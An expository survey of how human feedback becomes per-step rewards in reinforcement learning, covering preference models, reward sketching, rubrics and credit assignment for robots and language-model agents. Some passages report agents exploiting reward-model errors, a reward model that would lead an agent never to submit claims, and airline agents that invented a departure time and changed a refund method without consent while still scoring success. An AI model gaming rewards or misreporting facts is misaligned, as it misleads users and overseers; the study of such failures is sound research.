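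Comparing more than two attempts at a time yields more information. A full ranking of four clips can provide up to 4.6 bits. A fair test should hold the evaluators' time constant. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this with ten experts, who spent 21 minutes with a tool for comparing groups of behaviours and 21 minutes with an ordinary tool for comparing pairs. Agents trained on the group comparisons earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for pairs, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the tools were equally good, the group tool would still win seven or more sessions out of ten about 17% of the time.

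### Sketching the reward over time

A *reward sketch* records a judgement for every moment of an attempt or clip, unlike the verdicts above, which all cover the whole. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, developed the technique for a robot arm that lifted and stacked objects.

The evaluator sees a video with a graph underneath. As they draw a line across the graph, the video jumps to the matching frame, and the height of the line, from 0 to 1, records how close the robot is to finishing. A green band at the top means the task is complete. For a stacking attempt, the line might climb as the gripper closes on a green block, drop when the block slips, and reach the green band once the block rests on the red one. One person can annotate hundreds of frames a minute, so annotating a 20-second attempt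 with 200 steps probably takes less than a minute.

Annotators largely agreed about which moments of an attempt were better than others, but they used different scales. For the same moment, one person might draw the line at a height of 0.4 and another at 0.6. The researchers therefore trained the reward model to rank two frames from the same attempt correctly if the sketch separated them by more than 0.2, and to distinguish successful frames from the rest, rather than to reproduce the exact heights.

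Sketching works when people can tell which of two moments is closer to the goal. It works poorly for walking, because the robot repeats the same movements, and also for tasks where speed matters. When sketching suits the task, the extra detail can help a lot, as it did when a contractor drew curves for the apple-collecting agent.

Cabi and colleagues also used the sketches to reuse old recordings. They stored everything their laboratory's robots did, more than 400 hours, including failures and random movements. To teach a new task, people sketched a sample of the stored attempts. A reward model trained on these sketches then assigned rewards for the new task to all the stored attempts, even those recorded for other purposes. For stacking, people sketched 1,201 attempts, and there were about 41,000 recordings with those blocks.

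The robot's policy learned entirely from the stored recordings. In tests with ordinary blocks, it succeeded in 80% of lifting attempts and 60% of stacking attempts. These results are modest beside HIL-SERL's perfect scores five years later. But the relabelling was clearly important, because policies that learned only from recordings of the target task failed almost every time.

Relabelling also spreads mistakes. If the reward model overrates a useless movement, it overrates it in all 41,000 attempts. The early reward models gave high rewards to undesired behaviour, and the policies exploited this. A person then sketched rewards for examples of the bad behaviour, and the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy, typically two or three times for each task.

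### Rubrics and written critiques

A *rubric* is a list of criteria that the evaluator marks one by one. For the dinner claim, the criteria might be that the amount matches the receipt, the category is right and a manager approved the meal. Ten yes-or-no criteria can provide up to ten bits of information, but in practice they provide less because the answers tend to be correlated. Rubrics take longer than labels because the evaluator has to look for evidence on every criterion. The typical error in a rubric is a missing criterion. If the rubric leaves out the approval rule, for example, the agent that ticked the box gets a perfect score.

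A *written critique* is free-form, so the evaluator can tell the agent what it should have done, for example "the category should be meals, and you needed to ask Priya before ticking that box". Most other forms of feedback don't allow this. But the learning algorithm needs numbers, so a person or another model has to translate the text into them, and may make mistakes. Two evaluators who noticed the same faults may also write about different ones. If a critique doesn't mention a step, the step may have been fine or the evaluator may have missed it.

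### Judging the result and judging the manner

An evaluator can judge what the agent achieved or how it went about the task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends recording the two separately. A rubric scores how well the agent carried out each part of the task, and a yes-or-no label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at a restaurant that turns out to be full. The agent searches properly, finds no table and tells the user. A single score can't show both that the agent made no mistakes and that the task failed. A high score would credit the agent even though the user has no table, and a low one would penalise it for something outside its control.

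The opposite case is a task that the agent finishes correctly by improper means. Cao and colleagues looked for such cases with three language models from 2025: GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. The models acted as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The benchmark, τ-bench, awarded success mainly for reaching the right final state. The researchers then had GPT-5 read each transcript and judge six further points: whether the agent obeyed company policy, described the policy accurately, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A success counted only if the agent passed all six:

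$$U' = U \times I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_6$$

where $U$ is 1 if the benchmark recorded a success and each $I$ is 1 if the agent passed that point. One zero makes the whole product zero. Depending on the model and the setting, 27% to 78% of the recorded successes failed at least one point. The order of the models changed too. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but a lower rate once all six points counted (16% against 27%).

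In one of these cases, a customer wanted to move an Atlanta-to-Philadelphia flight to the next day, at the cheapest economy fare. The agent found the right flights but told the customer that the second flight left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. The customer asked for the refund as a travel certificate. When the system rejected the certificate, the agent sent the refund to a gift card without asking. The final booking still matched the expected one exactly.

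The outcome label for this attempt is "success". On a rubric, the attempt might pass for the flights and the fare, but fail for accurate information and for consent to the change of payment. A reviewer going step by step would approve the searches and mark the turns where the agent offered an invalid certificate, gave the wrong time, repeated it and switched the payment. Training on the outcome label alone would reinforce the invented departure time along with everything else. Training on the step-by-step review could discourage the marked turns without discouraging the good searches, but the reviewer would have to read nearly thirty turns.

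The model judge's findings held up fairly well when people checked them. They confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 findings, and about 95% of the 131 tainted successes from the airline tests, all of which they read. The product treats a misdescribed rule and an unauthorised payment alike, so the percentages are not rates of serious harm. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

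Checks on the final state can also be too harsh. In another conversation, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the airline's rules did not allow. The agent refused the cancellation and offered a new booking, which she accepted. The simulation ended before the agent could make the booking, so the database stayed unchanged and the benchmark recorded a success. If the agent had made the booking, which the rules allowed, it would have scored zero.

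Even among honest attempts, the same result can come from different weaknesses. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), several small web agents had success rates between 34% and 37%. One, UI-TARS, was good at finding the right item but poor at completing the final action. Another, Fara, looked at too little information before deciding. A developer who saw only the success rates would have no reason to train them differently.

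### What a preference between clips means

The two clips an evaluator compares usually come from the middle of longer attempts. The evaluator may prefer one because of what happened in it, how well the agent chose its actions, or where the agent ended up. The algorithm has to assume one of these reasons, and a wrong assumption can teach the agent the wrong goal.

Imagine a delivery van that loses 1 point for each street it drives and gains 10 points when it reaches the depot. From $d$ streets away, the most it can still earn is $10 - d$. This is the *value* of its position, written $V^*$. An evaluator sees three clips, each two streets long:

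- In clip A, the van starts 6 streets from the depot and drives two streets in the wrong direction, where it picks up a one-off bonus of 1 point.
- In clip B, it starts 6 streets away and drives two streets towards the depot.
- In clip C, it starts 3 streets away, drives one street in the wrong direction and comes back.

The most common interpretation, *summed reward*, assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more total reward, $\sum r$. Christiano and colleagues made this interpretation popular.

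Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed *regret* instead, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in situation $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left( \sum r + V^*(s_T) \right)$$

The best behaviour has a regret of zero, and people should prefer the clip with less regret.

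Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add the points in the clip to what the evaluator expects afterwards, $\sum r + V(s_T)$. They call this the *bootstrapped return*. Here $V$ is the evaluator's own estimate of the future, which may be wrong. If the evaluator happens to know the streets perfectly, the three readings give these results:

| | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C |
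|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Value at the end | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Summed reward (higher is better) | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward plus expected future (higher is better) | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Each reading ranks a different clip highest. A has the highest summed reward because of the bonus, B has the lowest regret because the van made no mistakes, and C has the best expected future because the van ends up closest to the depot.

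Luck also makes it matter whether an evaluator judges the outcome or the decision. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or gamble, with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. If the prize is 11 points, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent shouldn't. An evaluator who always prefers the clip that earned more points will rank a win above playing safe and playing safe above a loss, whatever the prize. Their choices therefore contain no information about whether to gamble. An evaluator who judges the decision will prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and playing safe when it is 9.

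Knox and colleagues tested whether summed reward or regret better predicts people's choices. They taught participants the rules of a delivery game much like the van example, then asked them to choose between clips. Excluding participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 people. The researchers scored each reading's predictions on a scale where lower is better and treating every choice as a coin flip scores 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57.

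Regret describes people's choices better than summed reward does, but neither describes them well. Their scores correspond to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of about 57% for regret and 54% for summed reward, compared with 50% for the coin flip. When there were few choices to learn from, training that assumed regret produced near-optimal driving more often than training that assumed summed reward, but with many choices both produced it.

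The regret reading assumes that evaluators recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is doubtful when the task is new to them. Marklund and Van Roy object that it also misinterprets choices based on mistaken beliefs. An evaluator who wrongly thinks that a tunnel leads from the end of clip A almost straight to the depot will prefer clip A. If an algorithm uses the regret reading and its model correctly includes no tunnel, it can explain this choice only by inferring that the evaluator likes the van to be at that spot. Marklund and Van Roy's method learns the reward and the evaluator's expectations separately, so it can attribute the choice to a mistaken expectation.

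The method recovered the correct goal from two simulated evaluators, one of whom had false beliefs about the map. It needed about 15,000 choices for reasonable accuracy on a grid of 25 squares, which would be a lot of human labour for such a small problem. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because the evaluator then expects the same future after either clip, and that expectation cannot affect the choice. Developers could easily select clips this way.

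*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage the wrong reading can do. If people choose clips partly for their expected future but the algorithm assumes they compared only summed reward, it will treat a promising situation as a reward in itself. Suppose submitting an expense claim is worth 20 points, each step with a claim open on the screen costs 1, and a new receipt turns up about every 100 steps. Evaluators prefer clips that end with a claim ready to submit, so the reward model gives that situation +1 instead of −1. According to the reward model, the agent earns about 0.2 points a step by submitting claims as they come and 1 point a step by keeping one claim open forever, so it never submits. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

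They prove this for a simple three-state example with the same structure. The problem arises only when the agent can rarely reach a reward but can stay in a promising situation. They expect both conditions in more complex tasks, but leave the general proof to future work.

Developers can also try to change how evaluators choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that people's choices matched summed reward or regret more closely when the screen displayed that quantity for each clip, or when people were taught to work it out themselves. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings but not others. When people were trained on one game and then judged clips from another, the summed-reward training carried over but the regret training did not, perhaps because the participants were tired.

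These differences matter mostly for tasks with many steps, because the readings are largely the same when a chatbot gives a single reply. For longer tasks, getting evaluators to follow the algorithm's assumption does not always produce a good reward function. People trained to use summed reward followed it more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices still performed comparatively poorly. Training people to use regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than leaving them untrained.

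## Turning one verdict into a reward for each step

The simplest approach to credit assignment gives every step the full verdict. If the accounts department rejects an expense claim, the algorithm makes all five steps less likely, including the four that were fine. This can work because good steps appear more often in accepted claims than in rejected ones, so the undeserved blame averages out over many attempts.

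It may take far too many attempts, though. Suppose each step offers four options and only one sequence of choices produces an acceptable claim. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts if the task has five steps, and about once in a million if it has ten. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, point out that the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the task's length when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

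Most methods therefore try to estimate a reward for each step. The standard way is to train a reward model so that the sum of its step scores predicts the evaluators' verdicts.

### From a choice between clips to a score for each step

Suppose an evaluator has compared two clips. The reward model gives every step of both clips a score, and the algorithm adds up the scores to get a total for each clip, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical formula from 1952, turns these totals into the probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip:

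$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 0.5 when the totals are equal and moves towards 0 or 1 as the difference grows. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

Here are two clips of three steps each:

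| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Clip 2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives clip 1 a probability of about 0.69. The *loss*, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's choice. If the evaluator chose clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If they chose clip 2, it is about 1.17, so training adjusts the scores more.

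Each step's score counts equally toward its clip's total, so a single choice changes all the scores in a clip by the same amount. When the evaluator chooses clip 1, training raises each of its scores in proportion to 1 − 0.69, or 0.31, and lowers each score in clip 2 by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scores in clip 1 become 0.531, 0.331 and 0.231, and the predicted probability rises to 0.73. The evaluator may have cared only about step 2, but we can't tell that from this one choice.

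The formula assumes that people's preferences depend on summed rewards. It also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the difference between the sums is large. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. The predicted probability then never goes above 0.95, and an accidental answer distorts the scores less.

### How several verdicts tell steps apart

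Different attempts contain different combinations of steps, and this is what allows an algorithm to separate them. Suppose the expense agent sometimes attaches the receipt, sometimes adds a comment and sometimes opens the help page. Call the unknown rewards for these actions $a$, $b$ and $c$, and suppose an evaluator scores three attempts:

$$a + b = 1, \qquad b + c = 0, \qquad a + c = 1$$

The only solution is $a = 1$ and $b = c = 0$, so all the credit belongs to the receipt. The first score alone is not enough to establish this, because it is equally consistent with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ or with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$.

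More verdicts help only if the attempts differ. If the agent adds a comment every time it attaches a receipt, a thousand scores will determine only the sum of $a$ and $b$. The reward model might then assign the reward to the comment, and the agent could learn to write comments and leave out the receipts.

A real reward model is a neural network and doesn't store a separate number for every step. It gives similar scores to steps that look similar, so a verdict on one clip also changes the scores of steps in clips that nobody has reviewed. A few hundred verdicts can therefore be enough for millions of steps, but a mistake in scoring one step can also spread to similar steps.

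### What the theory guarantees

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor turned the idea behind the three equations into an algorithm. Their agent receives one number after each attempt, the sum of the rewards for its steps plus some random noise. It also has a record of which actions it took in which situations. The algorithm estimates the step rewards by *least squares*:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_r \left[ \sum_k (d_k \cdot r - V_k)^2 + \lambda \lVert r \rVert^2 \right]$$

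Here $V_k$ is the score for attempt $k$, and $d_k$ counts how often the agent took each action in each situation. The product $d_k \cdot r$ is the score predicted from the step rewards $r$. The last term keeps the estimates moderate when there is little data.

The agent also has to try enough different combinations. One of the algorithms adds random noise to its reward estimates before each attempt, with more noise where the data leave the rewards uncertain, and then acts as if the noisy estimates were correct. This leads it to try actions whose value is still uncertain.

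Efroni and colleagues showed that one score per attempt is enough, in principle, for an agent to learn a nearly optimal policy. They proved a limit on the agent's total shortfall, which is how much less reward it earns over all $K$ attempts than the best policy would have earned. With high probability, the shortfall grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The limit on the average shortfall per attempt therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so a hundred times as many attempts reduces it about tenfold.

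The guarantee is weak for practical purposes. In a small task with 25 situations, 4 actions and 20 steps, where each step earns between 0 and 1 point, an agent can lose at most 20 points per attempt. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit for the version with random noise stays above 20 points per attempt, and so is uninformative, until about a million attempts. If the algorithm must also learn how actions change the situation, the figure is about 500 million. These are worst cases, and an agent may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

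Evaluators also rarely give a noisy sum of step rewards. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied a more realistic verdict, a single label of "good" or "bad". They assume that the probability of "good" is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of features that describe the whole trajectory and $w$ contains their unknown weights. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The features don't have to belong to single steps. One could record whether the agent asked a manager before it ticked the approval box, which depends on the order of two steps.

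The total shortfall over $N$ attempts again grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$, but the algorithm may be impractical for all but small problems, because choosing the next policy can take too much computation. A second version is efficient but needs stronger assumptions. The features must be sums over steps, and the agent must be able to explore all of them. Its limit grows as $N^{2/3}$, so cutting the average shortfall tenfold takes a thousand times as many attempts instead of a hundred. Both limits get worse when some trajectories are almost certain to be labelled good or bad, since those labels contain little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends the approach to graded scores for whole trajectories.

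The harder assumption to defend is that the rule behind the labels stays fixed and the algorithm is given the relevant features beforehand. An evaluator who becomes stricter as the agent improves isn't applying a fixed rule. The theory shows that sparse verdicts aren't a fundamental obstacle, but it takes experiments to find out how many a person must give.

### Human preferences in games and simulated robots

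Christiano and colleagues ran the experiment that made the reward-model approach popular. People compared clips of the agent's recent behaviour while the agent and the reward model were both training. The agent never received the task's official reward. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games. They also stopped ending a simulated robot's attempt when it fell over, as normally happens, because an agent could learn to stay upright from the length of its attempts.

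The clips lasted one to two seconds, or 25 steps in the Atari games. Contractors read a short description of the task before comparing clips. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded "can't tell" answers. The instructions asked for the clip "in which better things happen" and told contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. These instructions fit a formula that adds up the reward inside each clip.

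A comparison took three to five seconds on average, so a full experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. In the 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game, people saw at most 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the 50 million in a training run. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing cost about $25.

With 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human choices ranged from half as useful to just as useful as simulated choices that always followed the true reward, except on one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly more useful. The researchers had asked people to favour clips where Ant stood upright, and this guided the robot better than the official reward's bonus for standing.

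With 1,400 simulated choices, the agents did slightly better than those given the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it also credited behaviour that usually comes before success. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the scale of the rewards or a setting that encouraged exploration may also explain the difference.

The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, agents trained on 3,300 simulated choices matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, they improved a lot but never matched it. Agents trained on human choices usually did about as well as those trained on the same number of simulated choices, or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short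 clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game *Enduro*, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent trained on their choices beat one trained on the official score with the same algorithm.

Each task had only one training run with real human feedback, so some of these differences may be due to chance. One of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks.

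The method also taught behaviour that had no official reward. In under an hour, one of the researchers used 900 comparisons to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Training another robot to run on one leg took 800 comparisons, and training a car in *Enduro* to keep level with other cars took about 1,300.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated choices, to find out which ones mattered. The most revealing change was to collect all the comparisons at the start. The reward model was then trained only on the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent, and it captured only part of the true reward. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played rallies that repeated the same movements endlessly. People have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, because its behaviour moves away from what they have already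 judged.

On the robot tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames instead of clips. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks than learning from the clips' exact total rewards, because the size of those rewards varied so much. In the games, neither method was consistently better. Choosing pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed gave worse results on some tasks than choosing pairs at random.

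### Marks of progress within one attempt

Comparing clips is awkward when attempts have little in common. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained agents at DeepMind to follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated house. In one five-minute conversation a person might ask for a tower of white objects, and in another someone might ask what colour the bed is, so it is hard to say which went better.

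The researchers instead asked people to compare moments within the same attempt. An evaluator moved back and forth through a recording and marked where the agent made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, the agent deserved a positive mark for picking up the duck and a negative one for walking into the wrong room. Because evaluators could rewind, their marks could be more precise than the delayed reactions of someone watching live. The final dataset had 5.1 million marks on nearly 365,000 recordings, or about 14 per recording.

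A reward model learned to estimate how well the attempt was going at each moment $t$, written $U_t$. A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to the two values of $U$. The reward for each step is the change:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$$

Suppose the estimate starts at 0.1, rises to 0.5 when the agent picks up the duck, drops to 0.3 when it enters the wrong room and reaches 0.9 when the duck is on the shelf. The rewards are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6. They add up to 0.8, the difference between the last estimate and the first. Without discounting, an agent therefore can't gain by repeatedly picking up the duck and dropping it, as long as the estimate returns to where it was.

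The agents first learned by imitating human players, then practised while the system replayed instructions from old recordings. This was cheap, but the recorded person couldn't answer a question or react to a mistake. Even so, the training roughly doubled the success rate on a test of placing one object next to another. In live sessions, people judged 89% of interactions successful, just over 90% of the rate for human players. A model more than twice the size that was trained only by imitation did worse in the researchers' other tests.

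Agents trained on the programmed rewards for six standard test tasks did well on those tests but badly on instructions from people, which is the best evidence that the human marks mattered. The researchers repeated the whole process twice for building towers, with new recordings and marks each time. The second agent scored higher than human players on that task.

Abramson and colleagues warn that marks like these may produce short-sighted agents. People can easily see that the agent picked up the right object, but may not notice a step whose benefit comes three minutes later. Because every mark counts equally, an agent may also avoid an action that evaluators often mark as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

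### Updating the policy

Once each step has a reward, a second algorithm has to change the policy. *Policy gradient* methods do this by adjusting the policy's internal numbers in the direction that raises the expected return, $J$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_h A_h \, \nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) \right]$$

Here $\pi(a_h \mid s_h)$ is the probability of the action the agent took at step $h$, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change that would make that action more likely. The weight $A_h$ determines the size and direction of the change. In the simplest version, every step is weighted by the attempt's total score. Better versions use the *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that situation.

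For example, the expense agent picks "meals" at the category menu three times in ten. If "meals" leads to a return of 1 and "travel" to 0, the average is 0.3. The advantage is then 0.7 for "meals" and −0.3 for "travel", so training makes "meals" more likely.

If the reward model is right, the agent should switch to "meals" completely. But a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, and an agent that moves too far from this can exploit its errors. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting away from a *reference policy*, usually the one the agent started with:

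$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \beta \, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$D$ measures how different the two policies are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that difference. With the usual measure, the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each original probability by $e^{A/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\beta = 10$, the probability of "meals" rises only from 0.30 to 0.32. With $\beta = 1$ it reaches 0.54, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is almost 1. With a smaller penalty, the agent learns more from each verdict, good or bad.

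Some algorithms also limit how much each update can change the policy. Christiano and colleagues used one called TRPO for their simulated robots. The limit prevents one noisy batch of data from ruining the policy, but many small updates can still move it far from where it started. Abramson and colleagues penalised drift from the starting policy, and found that they needed the penalty only for the part that decided when the agent should speak. They also kept training the agent to imitate people, which similarly limits drift.

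### Step values from success labels

Recap, Physical Intelligence's method for training robots, starts with a single label of success or failure for each attempt. People judge the attempt on several points of quality, and the system combines their answers into that label. The robot's arms receive 50 commands a second, so the label for a 200-second attempt covers about 10,000 commands.

The method gives a reward of −1 for every step and a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt. A model then learns to predict the return from any moment onward, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action is calculated from how this prediction changes. Suppose the model predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs 400 more steps. If the prediction is 300 after the next 50 steps, the robot is 50 steps ahead. If the shirt slips during those 50 steps and the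 prediction rises to 500, the robot is 150 steps behind. Each attempt is labeled only as a success or a failure, but the model can estimate which moments helped by comparing many attempts.

Policy gradients are difficult to use with this kind of robot model because it doesn't provide an exact probability for each action. Recap instead labels each action in the training data "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and trains the policy to reproduce the action given the label. When the robot is operating, the label is always positive, so the policy can learn from failed attempts without copying them. Corrections by human operators are always labeled positive, which assumes that the operators are right.

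One experiment in *π∗0.6* shows the effect of practice with verdicts more clearly than the main results, which combine verdicts with human corrections. Robots folding T-shirts and shorts started with a policy trained on demonstrations, then practised without corrections for two rounds of 300 attempts each. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and by the end successful folds per hour had risen by 50%. A stricter test required the robot to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

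Assembling boxes was harder. In each round, the robots made 600 attempts alone and 360 with human corrections. Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second.

On the task of folding T-shirts and shorts, most of the gain depended on how Recap used the labels to update the policy. Physical Intelligence trained two other policies on the same data, one with a common policy gradient method called PPO and one by giving more weight to actions with a high advantage. Neither did much better than the policy the robots had before practice. This doesn't mean PPO is worse in general, since it normally learns from fresh attempts by the current policy and here it had to reuse old ones.

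### Credit over a language-model agent's long trajectories

Language-model agents have made the problem urgent again. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 56 methods, 31 of them for agents or for both agents and reasoning. Most of the recent methods start from an outcome reward that a program supplies, but a person's success label could replace it.

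A common baseline is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage depends on how its score compares with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Before any rescaling, every step in a successful attempt gets +0.75 and every step in a failed one gets −0.25. This avoids training a separate model to predict returns but, like the simplest approach, gives every step in an attempt the same number.

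*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which looks for situations that occur in several attempts. If six attempts reach the same category menu, the algorithm can compare what happened after the agent chose "meals" with what happened after it chose "travel". As *State2State* (2026) explains, the method adds this local comparison to the score for the whole attempt:

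$$A = A_{\text{attempt}} + \omega A_{\text{step}}$$

where $\omega$ sets how much the local comparison counts. No extra attempts are necessary, but the method depends on the same situation coming up more than once, which may be rare in long tasks.

The comparison can also penalize the wrong step. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) describes a failed attempt at a simulated household task. GRPO gave every action an advantage of −2.50. GiGPO gave its lowest value, −4.00, to a step that had achieved one of the task's milestones, because it compared that step with the same point in successful attempts, and this attempt failed later. In another attempt, which succeeded despite an unnecessary detour, GRPO gave every action +7.50, including those in the detour. The paper's method, BEACON, splits each attempt at its milestones and compares the segments between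 them. This should work best where milestones are easy to identify.

Other methods adjust the weight given to the local comparison. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces it when later events explain most of the difference in results. If only a fifth of the variation after the category menu comes from the choice made there, the algorithm keeps about a fifth of the step-level credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the balance for each step based on how improbable the agent's response was under its own policy. Both methods need very little extra computation.

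A third group of methods uses a model to estimate the value of each step. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) presents SCALE, which predicts the probability that the attempt will succeed and rewards actions that raise it, much as Recap does for robots. The paper also finds that a model can predict overall returns well and still rank individual actions badly, especially far from the end of the task. SCALE therefore gives the predictions less influence when they are unreliable. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a method that instead re-estimates the value of each step after the attempt ends, when the outcome can inform the estimate.

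*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) is the closest to the Bradley-Terry approach. Its method, iStar, trains a model on pairs of whole trajectories, one better and one worse, and derives a reward for every action from that model. The agent learns from both the step rewards and the final outcome. Human evaluators could supply such pairs directly, although reading and comparing two long trajectories takes far longer than comparing two-second clips.

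The evidence that these methods help is fairly consistent. SCALE improved results with three language models on five sets of agent tasks, and AdaStep did so with three models on three sets. The method that weighs steps by improbability had the highest average success rates of those compared on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These methods change how the algorithm divides credit among steps but leave the outcome reward alone, so the change in how credit is divided probably caused the gains. But much of this evidence comes from small models and simulated tasks, and the outcomes are more reliable than human verdicts.

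Better credit assignment also can't correct a bad verdict. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) observes that such methods mainly improve how an algorithm spreads a given reward over a trajectory. If an evaluator approves the airline booking despite the invented departure time, a better method may only identify more precisely which steps led to the approval.

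## Matching late feedback to the behaviour it was about

Even correct feedback can train an agent badly if the algorithm applies it to the wrong behaviour. Suppose someone watches the expense agent and presses a "bad" button when it picks the wrong category. People take a fraction of a second or more to respond to an action (the *reaction delay*), and by the time the signal arrives the agent is already attaching the receipt. An algorithm that applies the signal to whatever the agent is doing at that moment will teach it not to attach receipts.

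People who judge recordings can mark the exact step they are judging, but their verdicts arrive much later. If the agent files a claim on Monday and a reviewer judges it on Thursday, training on other verdicts may have changed the policy in the meantime. The time between an attempt and the use of its verdict in training is called the *labelling delay*.

### TAMER and the trainer's reaction time

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with reaction delay as part of TAMER, a method in which a trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns a model, $\hat{H}$, that predicts the feedback the trainer would give to each action $a$ in a situation $s$. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

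$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s, a')$$

Unlike most reinforcement learning algorithms, TAMER doesn't add up expected future rewards. Knox and Stone assume that trainers already consider an action's consequences when they approve or disapprove of it. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to trace a reward back through the whole attempt, and only has to work out which action in the last second or so the reward was for. Knox later got an agent to learn from human rewards while giving weight to future ones, and he suggests in a project summary on a University of Texas at Austin page that this could lead to something more powerful than TAMER.

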